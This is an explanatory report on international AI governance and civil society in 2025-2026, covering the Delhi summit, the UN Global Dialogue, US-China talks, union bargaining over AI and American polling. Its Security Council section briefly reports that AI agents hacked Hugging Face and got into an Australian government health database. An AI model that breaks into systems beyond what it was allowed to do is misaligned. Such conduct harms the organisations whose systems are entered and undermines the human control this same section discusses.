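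China talks more readily than the United States about human control but has also been wary of specific commitments. Reuters reported that neither country was among the 35 that endorsed a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain in February 2026. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, and defence is mostly a matter for the EU's member states.

States have also kept military AI out of the UN's main talks on AI governance and discuss it in separate security forums. This makes the main talks easier to hold, but it also means that a forum open to every country cannot deal with some of the uses that frighten people most, even though the same model may be used to write software for a bank and to plan operations for an army.

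### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first of four large summits took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

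The Paris summit of February 2025 focused more on the benefits of AI and on sharing them. About 60 countries, including China, signed its declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government said the text was too vague about global governance and national security. A stronger text might have won over Britain but would have pushed the United States further away.

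New Delhi hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The text dealt mostly with access to AI and its use in development, and its measures were voluntary.

The number of signatures rose as the summits' focus moved from AI's catastrophic risks to its opportunities. This may be partly chance, since there were only four summits and each host chose its own guests and themes. But we would expect this pattern if governments find it easier to agree on getting more AI than on limiting it.

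None of the four declarations is legally binding, but the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty binds the states that ratify it. They must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not cover national defence, and a state that has signed but not ratified it has few obligations under it.

### The UN Dialogue in Geneva

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies by consensus, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the UN record of the meeting, they are meant to promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides, goals that almost any government could support. The United States did not block the resolution, but a month later it announced its opposition to all such initiatives. CSIS thought American opposition greatly reduced the Dialogue's importance in the near term, because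 rules for a technology have little effect without the country that leads in it.

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 member states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations, with more than 60 ministers among some 3,000 participants. Companies, researchers and civil society groups also took part. The United States sent an official from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. Speaking for the EU, Roberto Viola asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline.

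The scientific panel, whose 40 members come from every region, presented its first report at the session. It warned that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the science. This may help governments that distrust one another to accept the same facts, but it also leaves the hard choices to the governments.

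The Dialogue's own co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN document lists several points of convergence:

- AI can bring benefits if countries weigh them against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Large gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them will take sustained investment and cooperation.
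- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few delegations would speak against any of these. They leave open whether a government should be able to stop a company from training a model, and how dangerous the model would have to be for that to be allowed. The summary is the co-chairs' account of a discussion. Governments did not negotiate it line by line, and it does not commit them to anything.

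*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, argues that the Dialogue's basic difficulty is its openness to everyone, which makes it legitimate but also makes it hard to get beyond what everyone already accepts. Tanner and colleagues describe a private meeting of officials and experts two weeks after Geneva, where several participants called the result a glass half full. More than one thought the Dialogue had given governments in the Global South their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract.

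The next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on a few priorities. The General Assembly has so far authorised no sessions after that, although the scientific panel has a three-year mandate.

### The United States and China

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council met to discuss frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI was making dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The meeting came two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent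 had got into a government database of health statistics.

Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Yet that same month the United States made a narrow agreement with China. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the administration announced regular talks on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

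These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a direct channel to Beijing creates no international body and gives no third country a vote. If an AI agent of unknown origin attacked an American power grid, the president would want to ask Xi quickly whether China was responsible, and Xi would want to do the same if China were attacked. Neither has to trust the other's intentions to see the channel's use, though each has to believe what the other says through it.

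Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

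In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. Bessent's version would cover far more, since armies already use AI to choose targets, route supplies and intercept missiles. "Involved" might mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer switched the system on. Because the two governments have no agreed text, neither could accuse the other of breaking the promise, and neither has explained how it would detect a violation.

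### The Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that the document sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

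The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Meta's absence fits Zuckerberg's view that each company should manage safety on its own. Google's absence is more surprising because Demis Hassabis had supported the direction of Amodei's plan, but a company may support testing in general and still dislike a particular text.

The Call probably changes little at first for Anthropic and OpenAI, since both had already agreed to let in outside evaluators. The alerts may be more useful, because a government with no frontier developer of its own, such as Canada's, could learn of a dangerous fault in a model its citizens use without waiting for press reports. But the Call includes no penalty for a company that doesn't disclose a fault, and a signatory can decide for itself when testing is "appropriate".

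### The vote of November 2026

Later in November, governments tried and failed to agree on a text about the UN's own AI work. Russia brought a draft resolution to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions and includes every member state. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

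Much of the draft was familiar. Its 13 paragraphs supported the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and affirmed the UN's central role in coordinating discussion of AI. They called for technology transfer, help with technical capacity, the protection of cultural and linguistic diversity, and stronger "digital sovereignty" (roughly, a state's control over its own data and systems). One clause required respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The draft did not cover military use.

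Russia's draft UN resolution on AI drew complaints during negotiations, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. Other governments accused Russia of setting up a parallel negotiation, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Geneva meeting, and paying too much attention to open-source technology. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said his delegation had removed the most problematic passages and kept the focus on developing countries.

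The changes did not satisfy the critics. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) summarises what they said on the day:

- The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun.
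- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
- The United Kingdom said that the need for a vote showed there was no consensus.

Few of these objections concern the help that the draft promised to poor countries, but Chumakov claimed that some states had opposed making such help a priority and resisted expressing concern about the concentration of technology in a few companies and countries. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from Russian state media, presents the result as a victory for countries that do not want a few powerful governments and companies to decide how they develop their technology. Both accounts could be partly true. A procedural objection lets governments easily oppose a text without attacking its popular parts, but they also care about procedure for its own sake, because whoever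 writes the first draft has an advantage in what follows. Some objecting governments might also have accepted much the same words from another sponsor.

The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, but reports disagree on the number of abstentions. Russian outlets report 42, which РАПСИ attributes to Chumakov, while EconoTimes reports 47, citing the UN's press release. The UN's figure is the better one. It also brings the number of participating states to 183, which matches the number that voted on a draft about sand and dust storms approved by the same committee.

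Abstentions do not count in such votes, so the 79 states in favour were a clear majority of the 136 that voted for or against, though only about two-fifths of the UN's members. Votes are common in this committee, and the United States is often almost alone in losing them. The text on sand and dust storms passed by 179 to three, and one on trade by 134 to three. Opposition to the AI draft, at 57 votes, was much wider than usual.

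The division was not simply between rich and poor countries either. Paraguay voted against the draft. Mexico voted for it but asked the others to respect the mandates the General Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money poorer countries would need to take part properly in the next Dialogue. Neither side answered this practical concern in its speeches about sovereignty or procedure.

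The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, but no vote had been reported by 5 December. The same states sit in both bodies, so the result will probably be similar, though some may change their votes. The resolution would not be legally binding. Its main effect would be on the next round of talks, where supporters could cite it as the will of the UN and opponents could reply that 57 countries had rejected it.

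### Would it take a crisis?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. The history of nuclear power gives this some support. Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986, governments had adopted one treaty requiring states to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and another on helping one another in an emergency.

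The events of 2026 are a small test of the idea. In July OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and the Australian case came to light in September. The Security Council's meeting, the incident channel between the United States and China, and the Paris Call all followed within four months. The timing does not prove that the incidents caused them, since company leaders were also calling for a slowdown and AI was improving quickly. But the incident channel and the Paris Call both include arrangements for sharing news of incidents, as one would expect if recent incidents had alarmed the governments involved.

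The events since July did not produce wider agreement, and the Second Committee still split in November. Someone who believes that a crisis would bring agreement can answer that nobody died and the damage was small. That may be right, but it makes the argument hard to test, because any crisis that fails to bring agreement can be dismissed as not bad enough.

Waiting for a worse crisis would also be dangerous, because AI might cause a disaster from which the world could not recover, as it could from Chernobyl. A crisis might even make governments less willing to cooperate. If a Chinese system caused serious damage in the United States, Washington might tighten export controls and speed up its own military programmes before it considered a treaty.

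The alternative is to build agreement gradually. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a single framework with annexes that governments can negotiate and put into effect. The framework would include shared scientific capacity and a common way to evaluate frontier models, link governance to fairer access, and make national rules work together without overriding them. It would therefore combine the safety testing that richer countries tend to want with the access that developing countries want. Zambia might have more reason to support such a framework than a text that comes with no funding.

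The gradual approach has a mixed record so far. Far more countries take part than in 2023, and they now share a scientific panel. But the General Assembly, which created the panel and the Dialogue by consensus in 2025, could not agree on a text about them a year later. The United States has also moved away from positions it held in 2024. Time is another problem. The panel reports that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. The Dialogue's first two sessions are ten months apart, long enough for at least one doubling and perhaps two.

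Chernobyl also shows that slow preparation can matter in a crisis. Governments could agree on the two treaties within five months partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on reporting accidents and on emergency help. Before the accident, governments had felt no urgency to make those guidelines binding. A convention on reactor safety took until 1994. If AI follows a similar course, a crisis would most quickly strengthen the measures governments had already worked out. So far they have done more on reporting incidents than on limiting what companies may build.

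## What do workers and campaign groups ask for?

At its June 2026 convention in Minneapolis, the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 American unions, easily passed *Resolution 7* (2026), which demands that working people decide "how and whether" companies develop and use AI. Yet several union leaders there opposed a moratorium on building data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. The federation's members include some workers who fear losing their jobs to AI and others who build data centres for a living.

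### Unions on both sides of the building site

Most of the AFL-CIO's demands concern AI at work, not frontier models. It wants employers to negotiate before they introduce AI, to tell workers what data they collect, and to have a person review automated decisions about hiring, pay and discipline. The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also says that workers should be free to override a system when safety is at stake, and that nobody should train AI on creative work without consent and payment. The licence for training large models would achieve little of this, because a model could pass every test for catastrophic danger and still help a warehouse manager punish a worker for taking a bathroom break.

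Data centres divide the unions more openly. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that spending on data centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in non-residential building. The electrical workers' union urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban. National Nurses United endorsed the moratorium bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March. Its co-president Jamie Brown said hospital executives were using untested AI to justify unsafe staffing levels.

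Other unions are in between. According to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), Sara Nelson, the president of the flight attendants' union, wants a slowdown, but her union had not formally endorsed the bill. The American Federation of Teachers does not support a moratorium, although its affiliate for university professors does. The federation also trains teachers to use AI in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

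As a compromise, the AFL-CIO demanded that union labour build the data centres and that their owners pay a fair share of energy and water costs. Nelson thought this did not go far enough. Todd Vachon, a labour scholar at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that the federation eventually worked through a similar dispute over climate change, but that AI is harder "because the actual technology is the threat".

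Office workers have more to fear from AI and less to gain from building data centres. In September Tyler Turner, who leads a union of office and professional employees, called on all unions to oppose data centres because of the technology they make possible. He was responding to an official from a local electricians' union who had defended data centres in the *New York Times*. AFSCME, a large union of public employees, complains in *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026) that officials facing budget shortfalls use AI as an excuse to cut jobs and services.

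Software workers have a few agreements but little bargaining power, since most American programmers have no union. In 2023 Microsoft promised the union at ZeniMax, a game company it owns, to give notice when AI might affect members' work and to negotiate if asked. Some programmers can bargain individually because their skills are scarce, but they will lose that advantage if AI makes those skills common.

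### The people who label the data

AI companies also depend on people, many of them in lower-income countries, who label training examples or remove violent material. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers employed through a contractor to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI had take-home pay of less than $2 an hour. Ninety-seven Kenyan data labellers, content moderators and other AI workers wrote to President Biden in 2024 to ask for help against what they called modern-day slavery.

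Moderators from several countries formed a global alliance in Nairobi in April 2025, with the support of UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions. They want living wages, secure contracts, care for psychological injuries and an end to punishing quotas. These are ordinary demands, but a contractor usually employs the workers, and the AI company can move the contract to another country if their labor becomes expensive. An American law that made employers bargain over AI would not cover them.

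In 2017, UNI published ten principles for ethical AI. They include a global body to govern AI, a ban on holding robots responsible for what people do with them, and a ban on an AI arms race. Slowing AI down could mean less work for data labellers, though, at least until that work changes or disappears.

### What the actors won

Performers have negotiated some of the most detailed rules on AI in any workplace. SAG-AFTRA, the American film and television performers' union, began talks with the major studios in February 2026. The union was particularly concerned about "synthetics", AI-generated characters that pass for human actors but do not depict any identifiable person. The best known is Tilly Norwood. Fortune (2026) described a proposed "Tilly tax", a fee that would make a synthetic cost as much as a real actor.

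The studios refused, and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* explains the alternative. A producer who wants to put a synthetic performer in a human role must notify the union, bargain with it, and show that the synthetic performer would bring "significant additional value" to the production. If they cannot agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than an actor's pay for the part. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects the process to take about a month, which could deter a producer who has already booked a studio.

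The contract does not define "significant additional value", but it requires the synthetic to be better than both a live actor and a digital replica, which is an AI copy of a particular performer. The performer must usually consent to a replica and be paid for it. Because a replica can do nearly everything a synthetic can, including stunts that would kill a person, a producer will find it hard to defend a synthetic on safety grounds alone.

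The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists further rules:

- Producers need consent before they use a replica to dub a performance into another language, if filming begins on or after 1 July 2027.
- When a producer uses a replica made elsewhere, for example by the actor, the actor gets at least a day's minimum pay, and residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would earn them.
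- Producers cannot use replicas to replace striking performers who had the right to refuse the work.
- A studio that sells an outside company a licence to train a public AI system on members' performances must tell the union and, if asked, discuss the terms.

The last rule is the weakest, since it gives the union a meeting but no veto. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* points out that the contract also prevents the union from striking over AI until 2030, and AI could change a lot by then. On 4 June, 91.42 percent of those voting accepted the deal. Se-kyung puts turnout at 19.25 percent, so fewer than one in five members voted for it. Many may have stayed away because they expected it to pass.

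Later developments were mixed. In July a production company announced that Tilly Norwood would lead a feature film. According to The New York Sun's *AI 'Actor' Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film*, the union replied that the character "has no life experience to draw from, no emotion". The contract binds only companies that have signed it, and Crabtree-Ireland has acknowledged that studios fear competition from AI companies outside the union's reach. AFP's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) reported in July that productions were using AI more and more openly.

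But other agreements followed. In October SAG-AFTRA asked its voice actors to approve a television animation contract that adopts the new AI terms (Lang 2026, *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*). A month later the British performers' union Equity won what it called the first collective AI protections in UK film and television (C21Media, *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers*). American screenwriters had already won AI rules in 2023, after a long strike. For instance, studios cannot make a writer use AI and cannot give AI a writing credit. The screenwriters' new contract, which runs to 2030, keeps the 2023 terms except where the negotiators changed them.

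### Is AI taking the jobs?

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came from a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and the researchers named AI as a possible cause.

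The 1.5 million figure is the gap between actual employment and a projection, so it assumes the old trend would otherwise have continued. That trend might have ended even without automation, because many companies hired too many people during the pandemic and higher interest rates then made expansion expensive. In February, the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) listed overhiring and streamlining alongside automation as reasons for the losses. It dated the start of the losses to late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared and few companies could have replaced anyone with it.

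A better test compares workers at the same company whose jobs are more and less exposed to AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen did this with American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). After allowing for shocks that affected a whole company, they found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar fall. This fits the Burning Glass finding about hiring and is stronger evidence that AI is involved, though employment in exposed occupations such as programming may have fallen for other reasons too. Employers' explanations are less useful, since a company that cuts staff may prefer to blame AI than weak sales.

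If the main problem is that companies are not hiring, unions will find it hard to solve. Advance notice, retraining and damages for replaced actors all help people who already have work. A graduate who cannot find a job has no employer to bargain with and, in most American states, has not earned enough to claim unemployment insurance.

### What the campaign groups want

Campaigners against superintelligence disagree about how much to forbid. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. Its signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants restrictions to begin much earlier. In *If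 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), its leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The Sanders-Casar bill would make its ban permanent, which the Future of Life Institute's statement does not ask for.

Groups concerned with discrimination and surveillance usually want rules for particular uses of AI. The American Civil Liberties Union helped Robert Williams sue after facial recognition software led Detroit police to arrest him by mistake. Under a 2024 settlement, the police can no longer arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition match. This rule applies whatever the size of the model, and the two sides didn't have to agree about AGI to adopt it.

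Civil-liberties groups can also oppose unions. *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026) reports that about 16,000 people signed a letter in June 2026 supporting the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised digital replicas. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends free expression online, opposes the bill because websites that fear penalties might remove parody and other lawful speech. Actors want fraudulent advertisements that use their faces taken down within hours, but satirists want someone to check material before it is removed.

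Supporters of open-source AI have a similar worry about licences. In 2023 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a joint statement arguing that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Open-source supporters would rather let many people look for faults than trust a few companies to find them. Groups that want a ban reply that scrutiny comes too late if others have already copied a model with a fatal fault.

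Religious bodies have concentrated on human dignity and responsibility. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. On 30 October he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, which is similar to UNI's concern. According to Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026), he also wanted human oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. He thought many of the right ethical principles were already known and the world now needed institutions, especially international ones, to apply them.

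People can oppose data centres without having a view about superintelligence. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) lists opponents' concerns as water, electricity bills, noise and air pollution. Opponents have won local ballots, including several in the November midterm elections, and a town that refuses a building permit has more direct power over AI than most campaign groups. However, building elsewhere may satisfy people who object to the noise, but not those who object to the AI.

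### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Campaigners have long disagreed about which harms deserve attention. The disagreement became bitter in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the biases and environmental impact of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper, wrote it with the linguist Emily Bender and others. They replied that the letter drew attention to hypothetical future minds and away from companies already exploiting workers, taking data and reinforcing discrimination.

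Critics like Gebru and Bender also suspect that talk of all-powerful AI helps to sell it. Those who fear a catastrophe answer that they criticise the same companies, and that a harm nobody can undo deserves attention before it happens. The two camps disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and about whom to trust. Black Americans whom police software has misidentified may reasonably ask why possible future victims should come before them.

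In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether attention to catastrophic risks makes people worry less about immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, they randomly assigned participants to read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants in every group remained more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

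The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, but fitting two concerns into a two-day summit is harder for a government than worrying about both is for a person. Before the Bletchley meeting in 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the AFL-CIO, protested that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Foundations' grants and legislators' time are also limited, and the experiments did not measure either.

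The camps have increasingly worked together. In 2025 unions, civil-rights groups, children's advocates and AI safety groups all opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. In the spring of 2026, 40 organisations sent Congress a letter asking it to put workers at the centre of any federal AI law and to let states go further. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists the AFL-CIO, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and a ministry of the United Church of Christ alongside Encode AI, a youth-led AI safety group. The Future of Life Institute signed after the letter was sent.

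The letter concerns jobs, privacy, discrimination and states' rights, and does not mention extinction. The safety groups could work with allies who did not share their forecasts, because a state that keeps the power to regulate hiring software also keeps the power to regulate frontier models. The alliance would be harder to maintain over a proposal to require licences for training models, which the EFF might see as a threat to open research and the electricians might see as a threat to their future contracts.

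### Whom do they represent, and who pays?

| Group | Who chooses its leaders? | Where does the money come from? | Whom might it overlook? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | Members, often through delegates | Mostly dues; some AI companies pay for training | People with no union or no job |
| Future of Life Institute | Its own board | Largely one cryptocurrency gift in 2021 | People already harmed by simpler systems |
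| Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded | Its own leadership | Foundations such as Ford and MacArthur | People at risk from AI that does not exist yet |
| EFF | Its own board | Many individual donors, some foundations | Victims of misuse who want faster removal |
| Catholic Church | Cardinals elect the pope | Donations, property and investments | Catholics who disagree, and everyone else |
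| Opponents of data centres | Residents, often informally | Volunteers and small donations | People in the next town |

Unions have the best claim to a mandate because members can vote their leaders out. But in 2025 only 5.9 percent of American private-sector workers outside construction were unionised, according to Bloomberg Law, compared with about 11 percent in construction. Construction workers, who gain most from data centres, are therefore better organised than many of the workers AI may replace. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, claimed in a press release about the federation's own polling that the "vast majority" of workers trust the labour movement most on AI. Even if they do, workers who say they trust unions have not necessarily chosen one to represent them.

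Critics of the catastrophic-risk groups often point to their rich donors. The Future of Life Institute received a gift worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency. Many other AI safety groups have depended on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he has since moved that stake into a nonprofit.

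Workers' and campaign groups also have potentially awkward financial ties to technology companies, their founders and unions. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years for AI that serves people. The Omidyar Network's money comes from the founder of eBay. Mozilla gets most of its income from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. The teachers' federation accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for its AI academy. The Economic Policy Institute, which helped to organise the letter to Congress, gets part of its funding from unions.

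None of this makes any group's arguments wrong. Donors probably influence which groups can afford staff in Washington more than they influence what those staff believe. Kenya's data labellers have few rich donors and no vote in American elections, and none of their organisations was among the 42 that eventually signed the letter to Congress.

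## What does the public want, and how far can surveys tell us?

Unions and campaign groups often claim public support, and the Future of Life Institute's statement calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in". Applying that condition would require measuring public opinion. Recent surveys clearly show that most Americans are uneasy about AI and want it to develop more slowly. The surveys are much less informative about which rules people would accept, or what they would give up to get those rules.

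### What Americans say

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. It includes only surveys that choose people at random and leaves out polls of "opt-in" panels, which anyone can join. Opt-in polls can be badly wrong. In one, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, only 3 percent agreed.

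All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones. The table shows two of them, by Pew and Ipsos, and two polls from September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports one of the September polls, by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The other is *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

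| Survey | When and whom | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 22–28 June 2026; 3,488 adults | How the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast or too slowly | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026; adults nationwide | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
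| Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026; 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

Many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. Pew lets respondents say they are equally concerned and excited about AI, and fewer than a tenth of Americans say they are more excited than concerned. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34 percent said good while 55 percent said harm. Supporters of AI can therefore cite Quinnipiac's 34 percent and critics can cite Pew's figure, and both would be reporting the surveys accurately.

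The share of people who say AI is moving too fast depends less on which answers a survey offers. According to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 percent said so in February, almost the same as in AP-NORC's poll. Pew reported 16 percent as "not sure", and its shares for "about right" and "too slowly" were lower than AP-NORC's. This suggests that people who say they are unsure would otherwise mostly answer "about right" or "too slowly".

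### Who worries more?

Americans' views of AI are a poor guide to views elsewhere. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries in a Gallup study published in September. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans call AI's present effect on society mixed, but 35 percent call it negative and only 10 percent positive.

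This may help explain why many governments in Asia and Latin America put access to AI ahead of limits on it. But comparisons between countries are rough. Ipsos surveys people mostly online, so in poorer countries it tends to reach people who are richer and more urban than average. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of the research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws mainly on American and British evidence and warns against applying it elsewhere.

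Using AI does not seem to reassure people. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid of the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". This does not prove that use causes worry, because wealthy countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, and the people in a country who worry may not be the ones who use AI most.

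Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55 percent of US adults under 30 are now more concerned than excited about AI, a majority for the first time. That only brings them level with people in their thirties and forties and those over 65. Fear for their jobs is a plausible reason, given the fall in hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI. In a YouGov poll (2026), 28 percent of adults under 45 said AI was moving at about the right pace, compared with 18 percent of older adults. Age differences are mostly small and depend on the question.

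Differences between the American parties are growing. In Pew's 2025 survey, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were concerned about AI. A year later the figures were 49 and 56 percent. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds a larger change since 2023, with the share of liberals who have that worry rising from 42 to 61 percent while the share of conservatives hardly moved, from 45 to 44. In AP-NORC's poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. That poll took place in the month when company leaders called for a slowdown and Trump rejected one, so some respondents may have been following their party's lead.

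The public still agrees on a lot. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important government priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Republicans and Democrats agreed on both, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), but Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 percent of Americans, including majorities in each party, think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

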